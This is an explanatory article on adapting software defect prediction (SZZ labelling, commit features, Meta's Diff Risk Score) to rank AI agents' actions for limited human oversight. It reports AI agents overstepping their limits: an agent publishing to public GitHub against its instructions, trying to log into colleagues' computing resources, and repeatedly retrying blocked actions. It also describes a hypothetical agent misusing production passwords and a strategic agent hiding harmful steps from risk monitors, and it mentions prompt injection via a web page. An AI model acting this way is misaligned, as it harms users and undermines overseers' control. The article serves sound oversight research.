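# Choosing Which AI Agent Actions to Inspect: Defect Prediction and Risk-Ranked Oversight

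## The oversight problem and the idea borrowed from software engineering

Risk-ranked oversight is a way of supervising AI agents when nobody has time to examine everything they do. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A cheap model or rule gives each piece of an agent's work a risk score, and people or expensive models then examine the highest-scoring work first. Software engineers have worked on much the same problem for over twenty years. Their method, defect prediction, uses past data to estimate which files or code changes are likely to contain faults, so reviewers know where to look.

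The argument for ranking changes by risk starts with how many there are. Programmers record their work in commits, each a saved set of edits to a project. GitHub, the world's largest host of code, recorded one billion commits in 2025, and by early April 2026 it was processing 275 million a week. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth to coding agents and cites it to explain why human reviewers struggle to find the risky changes. The numbers come from GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, quoted in Willison (2026). Daigle projected 14 billion commits for the year if growth stayed linear, and added that it would not.

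An EconoTimes article about agents' work on GitHub (2026) reports that the site logged 34.3 billion commits in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, and that its engineers separately counted 7.38 billion in September alone. The September figure is a little over five times that of September 2025, which implies about 1.4 billion commits in that month, more than the older count gives for the whole of 2025. The older and newer counts must use different definitions, so the fivefold rise within a single count is a safer measure of growth than a comparison between the two. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of September's pull requests (sets of edits submitted for review before they join the main project), up from 17% in March. In October 2025 GitHub planned for ten times its capacity, and by February it was designing for thirty times, mainly because of agents (GitHub, 2026).

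Commit counts understate the problem, because an agent may take dozens of steps for every commit and much of its work never ends in one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools which act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, grew from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. They illustrate the difficulty of monitoring these actions with a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Storing every model and tool call soon becomes impractical, and using a second model to check the first in real time adds computing cost. When the second model raises an alarm, someone who knows banking still has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

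Reviewers also tire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. A conscientious overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, the arguments it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other modules, all of which arrive faster than a person can read. Mitchell and colleagues recommend better interfaces, training and staff rotation. They do not propose ranking, but approval fatigue matters there too, because a bad ranking that fills the queue with mostly harmless items both wastes reviewers' time and makes them less attentive.

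### One coding session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The agent searches the project for the word "tax", opens two files, edits one and runs the tests. One test fails. The agent edits the file again, the tests pass, and it submits its edits with a short description.

Every tool call in that session is an action, whether it runs the search, opens a file, makes an edit or runs a test. The edits that the agent submits together make up a code change, which may be a commit, a pull request or, at Meta, a "diff". The transcript is the full record of the session, with the developer's instructions, the actions, each tool's output and, if the system logs it, the model's written reasoning. Researchers often call this record a trajectory. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering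 Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes it as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, where an observation is a tool's output.

Between the failing test and the passing one, the agent might also have opened a file of production passwords and used one to look up real customers' orders. The tax bug would still be fixed and the code change would look fine, so the problem would appear only in the transcript. A monitor is anything that watches for such problems, whether a person, a fixed rule (such as one that stops any command touching the password file) or another model. Inspection is the slow, expensive form of monitoring, in which a person or a strong model examines one item closely. The inspection budget is the total time, money or tokens available for inspections in a given period. Tokens are the fragments of text that companies count to meter the use of a model.

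People who study transcripts already read only some of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, and suggests drawing some at random and choosing others strategically. The strategic choice is a manual form of risk ranking, since it selects runs by signs of possible trouble, such as hitting a token limit or succeeding in so few steps that the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

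### Recall, precision and false alarms

Both fields often use four measures, which a made-up day of agent work can illustrate. That day, agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful, and a monitor flags 107 actions.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5%. The reviewer therefore gets roughly twelve false alarms for every harmful action flagged, even though the recall and false positive rate seem respectable.

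Precision falls as harm gets rarer, even if the monitor stays just as good. If the same 10 harmful actions were among 100,000, a monitor with the same 80% recall and 10% false positive rate would still catch 8 of them, but it would also flag 9,999 harmless actions, and precision would fall below 0.1%. Reviewers therefore need to know the rate of harm as well as the monitor's recall.

The fourth measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), applies to scores and needs no cut-off between flagged and passed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the day in the table, pairing each of the 10 harmful actions with each of the 990 harmless ones gives 9,900 pairs. A ranking that puts the harmful action higher in 8,910 of them has an AUC of 0.9.

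A ranking with an AUC of 0.9 can still be useless to a reviewer with limited time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the ranking places 99 harmless actions first and the 10 harmful ones directly after. Each harmful action outscores 891 of the 990 harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.9, but a reviewer who inspects the top 50 actions finds none of the harmful ones.

### From files before a release to single changes

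In early defect prediction, a team preparing a release scored each file or module, and testers concentrated on those with the highest scores. *KG-Commit* (2026), which proposes a newer prediction method, notes that these warnings come late and leave developers with a lot of code to read. Even a correct high score for a file of several thousand lines may not show them where to start.

Mockus and Weiss made predictions for a smaller unit, the individual code change. They used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measurements into a probability, to predict which changes to 5ESS, a large telephone switching system, would cause failures. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) credits them with the first study of this kind. Later researchers extended the approach to open-source projects, and it became known as just-in-time defect prediction because the model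 scores each change when someone submits it. The reviewer reads a few dozen lines instead of a whole file, and the author still remembers writing them. The survey *Predictive Models in Software Engineering* (2020) judged this form to be of more practical value than prediction for classes or files.

Most of this research treats prediction as a yes-or-no classification of each change. Tran and colleagues, who work on security vulnerabilities, point out that this ignores how little time developers have to follow up on the results. They therefore also treat prediction as a ranking problem. The model scores every commit and lists the highest scores first, and they measure how many of the vulnerable commits a developer would reach within a fixed amount of effort. Somebody with a day's worth of agent transcripts and an hour to spend on them faces a very similar task.

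### What corresponds to what

In agent oversight, a harmful action corresponds to a faulty code change. Reviewer hours correspond to human time or, if a strong model does the inspecting, tokens. A software project that the prediction model has never seen corresponds to a new agent, or to a familiar agent working in a new codebase. The history of bug fixes that a defect model learns from corresponds to whatever past transcripts someone has read and judged.

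The analogy is imperfect. A defect is code that fails to do what its author wanted, but the lookup of customers' orders in the tax example worked perfectly, and no test would have failed because of it. Timing differs too. A team can hold back a code change until someone has looked at it, but a deleted file or a sent message takes effect at once. Mitchell and colleagues give such costly or irreversible steps as a reason for supervising agents while they run. Someone who ranks a day's actions overnight may find the harm too late to prevent it.

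A team can handle both mismatches by scoring actions before they run and defining harm more broadly than failure. The correspondence could fail more seriously in three other places.

One difficulty is that harmful actions are rare, and reliable labels for them are rarer still. Labeling is difficult even in software, where a bug can usually be identified from its fix. Tran and colleagues compared three automated ways of finding the commits that fixed vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two of the methods used the same information but agreed on only 16 commits, while 113 were unique to one and 145 to the other. The third method, which searches commit messages for keywords, returned 1,086 commits, 951 of which neither of the others had found. Someone must then trace each fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw, which is harder than finding the fix. For one OpenSSL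 vulnerability, two versions of the standard tracing algorithm identified different commits as the source.

This damaged the rankings less than one might expect. When Tran and colleagues trained models on the different sets of labels, those trained on labels from the stricter automated method for finding fixes did about as well as those trained on hand-made labels. Noisy labels can evidently support a usable ranking. But those labels all start from some public trace of a vulnerability. Agent misbehaviour often leaves no such trace, because usually nobody files a fix when, for example, an agent reads a file it should not have read.

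Agents also change quickly, so defect models probably go out of date faster on their code than on ordinary software. Even on ordinary software, the characteristics of changes that later need fixing shift over time, according to a 2018 study by McIntosh and Kamei cited in *KG-Commit*. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to their origins and found that agents' pull requests contained a consistently lower proportion of bug-inducing commits than people's did. The agents' proportion also declined over time, perhaps because the underlying models improved. Some of that decline may be an artefact, since people have had less time to find and fix bugs in recent code. If any of the decline is real, though, a risk model trained on last year's agents is fitted to agents that fewer and fewer people use.

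An agent may also react to the ranking, which a bug cannot do. A strategic agent, meaning one that chooses its actions based on how monitors will inspect them, could put a harmful step where scores tend to be low. No results from defect prediction show how well a ranking works against such an agent.

### How little direct work there is

Little work applies defect prediction directly to agent oversight, and most of the closest work predicts something else. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses features known at submission to predict whether maintainers will accept a pull request and how much discussion it will need. The AUC for acceptance was moderate, described in the paper as good enough for sorting a queue but not for making automatic decisions. Prediction errors were similar for human and agent pull requests, although reviewers discussed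 the agents' work more. That similarity is mildly encouraging for applying defect prediction to agents. However, acceptance is a poor measure of harm, because maintainers reject many harmless changes and may accept a harmful one that looks tidy. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) predicts the number of comments and reviews an agent's pull request will attract, and explicitly presents this as a shift in focus from defects to the burden on reviewers.

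Research on AI agents also scores risk and budgets inspection, but with different methods. *AURA* (2025) scores each action's risk by rating it along several dimensions and adding up the weighted ratings. The weights reflect someone's judgment of what matters, whereas a defect model would fit them to a record of which past actions turned out badly. *BRA-Audit* (2026) is closer to defect prediction in its use of a budget. It distributes a fixed number of calls to an auditing model among agents that pass information to one another, aiming to keep down the total amount of unchecked information flowing onward. This objective gives priority to agents whose output reaches many others and does not take into account their records of faults.

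Srikumar and Nguyen also urge companies to monitor high-stakes deployments more heavily than low-stakes ones, and some developers already run checks that need few resources before those that need more. But a team still can't tell from this how many harmful actions it would catch per hour of inspection if it ranked actions the way software engineers rank commits. For now, the answer has to come from two separate literatures, one on faults in mostly human-written software and the other on monitoring agents.

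## How a defect prediction model is built

To build a defect prediction model, a team collects past code changes, labels the ones that caused faults, and describes each change with a few numbers. It then fits a formula that predicts the labels from the numbers and uses it to score each new change. The labels account for most of the work and most of the doubt about the results, while fitting the formula is usually easy.

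The changes come mostly from a project's version history. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) gathered more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. The open-source projects used an old version control system that recorded each edited file separately, so the researchers first had to group edits into changes. They counted edits as one change if the same developer had submitted them with the same message within 200 seconds.

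### Tracing a fault back to its cause

Nobody marks a change as faulty when submitting it. The evidence arrives later, when someone fixes the fault, so researchers work backwards from the fix. Their standard method is the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), who described it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*. It has three steps:

1. Find the fixes. SZZ searches the messages that developers attach to their changes for bug numbers and words such as "fixed". It then checks each match against the project's bug database, for example by looking up whether the developers really did resolve that bug.
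2. Find the repaired lines. SZZ compares the file before and after the fix and lists the lines that the fix altered or removed.
3. Find who last touched those lines. Version control systems store this for every line, and SZZ labels the earlier change as the one that introduced the fault.

In the paper's worked example, a fix for a bug reported on 3 April 2003 changes three lines of one file. John wrote the first line on 12 February, Kate changed the second on 23 May, and Mary changed the third on 10 June. Kate's and Mary's edits came after the report, so they could not have caused the bug. That leaves John's line, which divides a number by zero.

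SZZ misses many faults because it can only trace bugs whose fixes it can link to a bug report. Śliwerski and colleagues could link only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming tool, and 55% of those in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. Most of the changes that caused the other bugs remain labeled "harmless" in the data.

SZZ also picks out the wrong changes. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fix that deletes both a faulty line and a line that loads a library. SZZ may trace the bug to the change that added the library. Deleted comments and redundant code cause the same mistake, although later versions of the algorithm skip comments, blank lines and formatting.

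Better filtering would not help when the fault lies outside the lines the fix changes. *KG-Commit* describes a commit that moves a file to a new folder without editing it. Another file still refers to the old location, so the project no longer compiles. A developer would probably fix this by updating the reference. SZZ would then trace that line to the person who first wrote it, perhaps years earlier, when it was correct, and the commit that moved the file would keep its "harmless" label.

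Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, cite earlier research to argue that such tracing can be extremely inaccurate and that this greatly harms change-level prediction. The OpenSSL and Linux experiments by Tran and colleagues are more reassuring, at least for security flaws. They tested every combination of four ways of finding fixes and four ways of tracing them back. For classifying and ranking commits, the most reliable combination was to identify fixes by hand and trace them with a version of SZZ designed for vulnerabilities. Models trained on these labels did significantly better than those trained on labels from 11 of the 15 other combinations. For locating the vulnerable line within a commit, the best combination was to find fixes with a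 strict automated search and trace them with a language model. A team that only wants to rank changes can therefore apparently use rougher labels than one that wants to find the exact line.

Researchers have two main ways of improving the labels. One is to clean them up afterwards. Sun and colleagues train a model on part of the data, use it to estimate how trustworthy the remaining labels are, and drop the doubtful examples before training the final model. That model ranks the lines a fix deleted by how likely each is to be the root of the bug, and its recall is 0.827 when only the top-ranked line is counted. It improved on the three methods they compared it with by a modest 1.7% to 6.2%. The other way is to use a language-model agent to do the tracing, as *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) does. That paper also mentions a collection of 76,046 pairs of fixes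 and causes that developers had linked themselves, which gives researchers something better than SZZ's own output to test against.

The other way to get labels is to have people investigate each failure. Meta does this for every serious incident and records which code change, if any, triggered it. Amazon's Prime Video requires a similar written review. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract commits from 377 such reviews, then had experts check the links between commits and incidents, which left 149 risky commits. These labels are much more trustworthy than SZZ's, but they are few and cover only faults that caused incidents. Anyone labelling agent transcripts would probably have to label them this way too.

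### The wait for a label

In the worked example, John's change looked harmless until a bug was reported 50 days later. SZZ could not label it as defective until the bug was fixed, at least 118 days after he made the change. A model trained before the fix would have learned from John's change as an example of safe code.

*KG-Commit* includes this wait in its tests. The model scores each commit as it arrives, receives the true label 50 commits later, and refits every 200 commits. It also keeps adjusting its cut-off, the score above which it flags a commit as faulty, because no single cut-off suits every project. By the end, the cut-off was 0.25 for one project and 0.75 for another.

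Varying the wait from 0 to 200 commits made almost no difference on most of the 11 projects. However, a wait counted in commits can be short in days. Apache Camel, the largest project, received a commit about every five hours on average, so 50 commits took roughly ten days and 200 took six weeks, far less than the wait in the SZZ example. The wait had a visible effect only on Zookeeper, where commits came about five days apart and 50 took almost nine months. Zookeeper also had the shortest history, which may explain the effect instead. The result therefore doesn't show that a delay of several months is harmless on a busy project. Agents work faster still, so even a week's delay could leave thousands of actions without labels.

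### Describing a change in numbers

Kamei and colleagues described each change with 14 measures in five groups, and *KG-Commit* calls this set standard.

| Group | Measures | Why they might predict faults |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand | More new code leaves more room for mistakes |
| Diffusion | Number of subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits spread across the files | The author has to keep more places in mind |
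| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Files with past faults tend to have more of them |
| History | Number of developers who edited the files before, average time since the last edits, number of separate changes those last edits belonged to | Files that many developers have edited contain more defects |
| Experience | Author's earlier changes, the same count weighted towards recent years, and earlier changes to the same subsystem | Experienced authors introduce fewer faults |

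A program can compute all of these from the version history without analyzing what the code does. The most complicated is the spread of edits, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is distributed. If a change alters 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, its entropy is 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, 1.58, gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 (every edit in one file) to 1 (a perfectly even spread).

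The same measure can predict defects better in one project than in another. Śliwerski and colleagues found that in Eclipse, 24% of bug fixes later needed a fix of their own, compared with 8% of other changes. In Mozilla, the rates were much closer, at 45% and 38%.

The size of a change does not always help predict defects. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues found that their best model did no worse without the counts of added, deleted and modified lines. Removing measures of the code's structure, such as its length and number of branches, reduced its performance the most. They never used the author's experience, partly for privacy and partly so that the model would work on projects with no history.

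### Fitting the formula and scoring a change

Kamei and colleagues prepared the data before fitting the model. They removed measures that nearly duplicated others, such as the number of directories, which nearly duplicated the number of files. They took logarithms so that a few very large changes would not dominate. Because faulty changes were a minority, they also randomly discarded harmless ones from the training data until the two groups were equal in size. Otherwise, a model can do well in training by labeling nearly every change harmless.

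They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the weights that best reproduce the known labels. Here is an invented formula with three features, where ln is the natural logarithm:

z = −6 + 0.5 × ln(1 + lines changed) + 0.4 × ln(1 + files changed) + 2.5 × (1 if any of the files has caused an incident before, otherwise 0)

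risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose change A edits 20 lines of a payment file that caused an outage last year, and change B edits 400 lines across ten files with no history of problems.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| Lines changed | 0.5 × ln(21) = 1.52 | 0.5 × ln(401) = 3.00 |
| Files changed | 0.4 × ln(2) = 0.28 | 0.4 × ln(11) = 0.96 |
| Earlier incident | 2.50 | 0.00 |
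| z | −1.70 | −2.04 |
| Risk score | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The small change ranks first entirely because of the file's record. Without the earlier outage, its score would be about 0.015. A reviewer can see this from the table, and that transparency is one reason companies keep using logistic regression when more elaborate models are available.

### How accurate the classic model is

Kamei and colleagues flagged every change with a score above 0.5. Averaged over the 11 projects, the model classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of the faulty ones, and 34% of the changes it flagged were faulty. The 68% accuracy is not enough to judge the model by, because only about 20% of changes in the open-source projects introduced a fault. A model that flagged nothing would be right about 80% of the time on those projects and catch no faulty changes.

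Recall and precision are more informative. The average open-source project received 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were faulty. The model would flag 3.4 of them, 1.3 correctly and 2.1 wrongly. Two unnecessary checks a day is a small price for catching two-thirds of the faults, but it depends on faults being common. In one commercial project only about 2.5% of changes were faulty, and precision was very low. (The researchers also ranked changes under a limited reading budget, and found 35% of the faulty ones with 20% of the effort.)

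These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. The researchers split the changes into ten parts without regard to date, then trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth. *KG-Commit* compared random splits like these with predictions made in order of arrival. Predicting in order lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.72 for logistic regression, and from 0.81 to 0.77 for a stronger method that combines many small decision trees.

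The same caution applies to the Prime Video study, which also ignored dates and reported far better results. Its tree-based model caught 79% of the risky commits with a precision of 93%, while logistic regression on the same features caught only 20% with a precision of 12%. Kurup and colleagues also tested the tree-based model on a public collection of Apache projects, where it had a recall of 0.875 and a precision of 0.689. With one faulty commit in twenty, that implies an AUC of at least 0.85. *KG-Commit* reported much lower AUCs for similar models on projects from the same collection, even with random splits. Different features may explain the gap, but the result would be easier to trust if the model were tested on commits in order of arrival.

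### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The best-documented industrial example is Meta's Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a diff (a code change) will cause a "SEV", Meta's term for a serious incident such as an outage of a core function or a privacy problem. Meta built it to loosen its code freezes, the periods around holidays and major events when engineers could not add code. At first, the freezes blocked nearly all changes. Later, experts listed the parts of the codebase they considered dangerous, and engineers needed a reason or an approval to change them. In a historical test, the experts' list would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of the ones that caused incidents. According to Mockus and colleagues, a statistical model that held back the same share of diffs would have caught 60.8% of the ones that caused incidents.

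Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the logistic regression that Meta used in production. The engineers chose about a dozen features from nearly 100 candidates:

- the number of lines added and deleted, relative to the size of the file
- whether the diff creates new files, and whether it does nothing else
- the number of files it touches, and the number of people who have edited them
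- whether the same file or folder was involved in an earlier incident
- whether the code belongs to a critical service
- the complexity of the files and their programming languages
- whether the author created the file, and how many diffs the author has landed (added to the shared codebase)

The team building the model valued ease of explanation as well as accuracy, because developers wanted to know why the system had stopped their work. In one version of the model, diffs with more reviewers and better-tested code were scored as riskier. Mockus and colleagues explain that developers already sense which code is dangerous, so they test and review it more. The prediction may be sound, but a developer could conclude that testing less would lower the score. Because many features overlapped, the team could replace such measures with others that predicted about as well and led to better advice for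 developers.

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 diffs from July to October 2023, all later than the training data. Of these, 305 (0.17%) had caused an incident. The table shows what share of those 305 each model would have caught.

| Share of diffs held back | Chosen at random | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model | Language model relative to regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
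| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 times |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 times |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 times |

At the strictest setting, which flags the riskiest 5% of diffs, the regression catches nearly four times as many incident-causing diffs as random selection would. Even so, only about 57 of the roughly 9,050 flagged diffs caused an incident, or one in 160. Meta can tolerate this because a false alarm often means only a delay until Monday or a short written justification. The same ranking would be much less useful to someone who had to inspect every flagged item closely.

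### Turning a language model into a scorer

The regression's main weakness is that it does not use the code itself as input. A diff that only adds comments cannot cause an incident, but it may get a high score because the file is one where earlier changes caused problems. A language model can read the change itself, but it is hard to get a usable score from one. Abreu and colleagues decided against asking the model to write out a score, because those scores would not be on a consistent scale from one diff to the next.

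They fine-tuned the model instead, training it further on labelled examples. Each example contained a diff's title, test plan and code changes, followed by a "1" if the diff had caused an incident and a "0" if it had not. The model learned to continue any diff with one of those two characters. A language model computes a probability for every token it knows before picking the next one, so the system scores a new diff using the probabilities of "1" and "0". If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.03 and "0" a probability of 0.96, the risk score is about 0.03. A diff that scores 0.05 ranks above it, even though the model's best guess for both is "0".

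Such scores work for ranking but not as estimates of probability. Incidents were so rare that Abreu and colleagues rebalanced the training data, reducing the ratio of harmless to harmful diffs from about 430:1 to 5:1. This multiplies the apparent odds of an incident by about 86, so a score of 0.5 from an otherwise accurate model would correspond to a true risk of just over 1%.

Models that read the code did not always rank diffs better than the regression. An older kind of language model caught only 0.61 times as many incidents as the regression at the 5% setting. The newer models also did worse than the regression when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and fed each model's internal representation of a diff to a separate classifier. The best model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and beat one with 34 billion. Abreu and colleagues attribute this to its earlier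 training on Meta's past diffs, which the larger model lacked. Prompting also did badly at Prime Video, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was given six labelled examples. It caught 78% of the risky commits, but only 16% of the commits it flagged were risky.

Meta has since adopted the approach. Its engineering blog describes a Diff Risk Score built on a fine-tuned Llama model, with 19 uses across the company. During one sensitive period in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would previously have blocked.

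### The code-freeze deployment

Meta ran the first big test in production over three days in July 2023, using a simpler model that scored files rather than diffs. It held back 26% of changes, and engineers landed about a third of those by giving an accepted reason. Traffic broke records, and Mockus and colleagues report no incidents.

The larger test was the winter holiday period that began in November 2023, when the diff-level model held back 16% of changes. Engineers landed 5.7% of all changes despite the flag by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, engineers landed 42% more changes and Meta had 52% fewer outages. Mockus and colleagues call the model "enormously effective".

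These figures do not show that the model caused the large drop in outages. The code, staff, tests and traffic could all have changed over the year. If the previous winter was unusually bad, outages would probably have fallen anyway. Mockus and colleagues give percentages without the number of outages, so a reader cannot judge how much of the difference might be luck.

Their historical test also suggests that something besides holding back changes helped reduce outages. The model caught 60.8% of the harmful diffs in that test by holding back 27.3% of all diffs. In the winter it held back far fewer, and engineers landed more than a third of those anyway. Yet with 42% more changes and 52% fewer outages, the number of outages per landed change fell by about two-thirds. Holding back changes is unlikely to have produced a drop that large even compared with having no freeze, and the previous winter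 had a freeze. Perhaps engineers improved the flagged changes before landing them, or took more care because they knew the system was scoring their work. Those would be benefits of the tool, but a year-on-year comparison cannot separate them from the effects of everything else that changed.

To find out, Meta could switch the model on for randomly chosen teams or weeks and compare them with the rest. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes live experiments Meta has run on the related question of who should review the riskiest diffs.

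## Scoring an agent's actions, files and transcripts

Meta scores diffs because it has to decide whether to release or hold back each one. Someone supervising an agent can score each action, the files or code change the agent leaves behind, or the transcript of the whole session. This choice affects which harms a score can reflect and whether a warning comes early enough to prevent them.

### What each unit shows and hides

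A monitor can stop a single action before it has any effect, and a reviewer can judge it quickly because it is often only a line long. But one line is rarely enough to understand the action. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a tool can do from what a particular call to it would do. A tool that runs shell commands is harmless when the agent uses it to list local files, but dangerous when the agent has just read a web page with hidden instructions to find passwords and send them elsewhere. A score based only on the tool's permissions is the same in both cases.

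A code change presents the results in one place and in a form reviewers are used to. It leaves out everything the agent did without editing a file, such as the lookup of customers' orders in the tax example. The code can also look better than it is. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second repaired a fault that the first had introduced. The median gap between the two was 88 days. They then gave the original tasks to eleven models. On average the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the same fault. When the researchers described the fault to the models, the average rose to 91.2%. In 129 of the 212 cases the fault produced a wrong result without any error message, so a reviewer would have had little to notice.

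Some harms arise only from the sequence of an agent's actions, which the transcript records. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. On one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on GitHub, so the model published its work there on a public project. Incidents like this led OpenAI to pause access to the model. The company concluded that a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable outcome, so a monitor also has to consider where the steps are heading.

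OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it unfolds, and can pause it and alert the user. To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of real situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The cases it rated low severity included one in which the model tried, without good reason, to log in to computing resources that belonged to other employees. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the account gives no counts and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did the first time.

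A reviewer can't tell from a single score for a long session or a long file which part to inspect, and by the time a transcript is finished, it is too late to stop any of the actions in it. A reasonable compromise is to score each action before it runs, using some features calculated from the session so far. The monitor can then still stop the action, and the score reflects some of the context.

### Which defect features carry over

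Most of the measures that Kamei and colleagues used for code changes work unaltered on code that an agent wrote. *Raise or Check?* (2026) already uses such measures to estimate each change's risk of containing a vulnerability and to set how much extra fuzzing (testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) to run. The measures need more adaptation for single actions, and the table shows how each one might translate.

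| Defect feature | For an agent's code change | For a single action |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added and deleted | Number of files, records or people affected |
| Spread | Files and folders touched | Whether the action reaches beyond the project |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a bug | Whether the action serves the user's request |
| History | Earlier faults in the same files | Earlier incidents with the same file, database or account |
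| Criticality | Whether the code belongs to a critical service | Whether the action touches production systems, money or regulated data |
| Author experience | Little use | Little use |

Size needs the most adapting when defect prediction is applied to agent actions, because a command of a dozen characters can delete a whole folder. Spread is easier to adapt; for example, the labelling scheme in *AgentTrust* (2026) raises an action's risk by one level each time its reach widens, from the project to the user's other files, the operating system or the internet.

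The purpose of a change is still easy to measure but harder to interpret. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found bug-fixing words in 55.4% of the commit messages from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 41.8% of the messages people wrote in the same projects. The rate also depends on how people deploy an agent. Fixes made up 27% of the pull requests by Devin, Cognition's coding agent, but 46% of the commits it made directly. A model trained on one kind of submission could therefore misjudge how risky a fix is in the other.

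Experience, measured by counting earlier changes, loses almost all its meaning when an agent makes the changes. The count indicates how well a person knows the project, but for an agent it mostly indicates how often people have used it. The same agent name may also cover several different models over a year.

The person behind the agent may be a better guide. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, quick answers to questions and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after it was merged. When a contributor was new, respondents cared more about how that person took part in the review than about the reputation on their profile. A risk model could include some of these signals, such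 as whether a named person has taken responsibility for the code. But the survey recorded what reviewers say they look for, which may not predict faults, and an agent can write a persuasive rationale for a bad change.

### Features with no equivalent in defect prediction

Reversibility matters more for agents' actions than for code, because a team can usually restore code to an earlier version. *AgentTrust* rates any action with permanent effects as at least high risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a weight: 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1.0 if it reads from outside services, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5.0 if it makes irreversible ones, such as wire transfers. The paper warns against just adding up the weights. An agent with eleven tools that only read internal data would score 5.5 and outrank an agent whose only tool sends wire transfers.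 Summing the scores of the actions in a transcript would cause the same problem, because the longest sessions would rank highest.

Scoring actions by reversibility can miss privacy harms. In the tax example, looking up real customers' orders changes no data, so it would get the lowest weight on this scale, yet nobody can undo the disclosure. Adding a feature for the permissions an action uses helps to catch such harms. *AgentTrust*'s rules raise the risk level of any action that reads a file of passwords or keys and trigger at least a warning, and they block attempts to send the contents elsewhere.

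The distance between an action and the user's request is harder to measure, because someone or something has to interpret the request first. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a language model to label whether the user wants any action, how clear the aim is, and whether the request carries a risk such as exposing private information. "Find out why the shop charges the wrong tax" is clear and fairly safe, so opening customer records would stand out. *RATION* (2026) leaves part of the judgement to the agent. When some measured quantity passes a threshold, the system withholds the tool call once and tells the agent to reread the request and propose the call again only if it is necessary. This might help an agent that has lost track of its task, but it offers little protection if the agent misunderstood the task from the start.

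Repeated denials are a signal that is easier to compute, because a program can count them without interpreting anything. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. One blocked action can be an innocent mistake, such as a mistyped file path, but several different attempts at the same forbidden result are more worrying.

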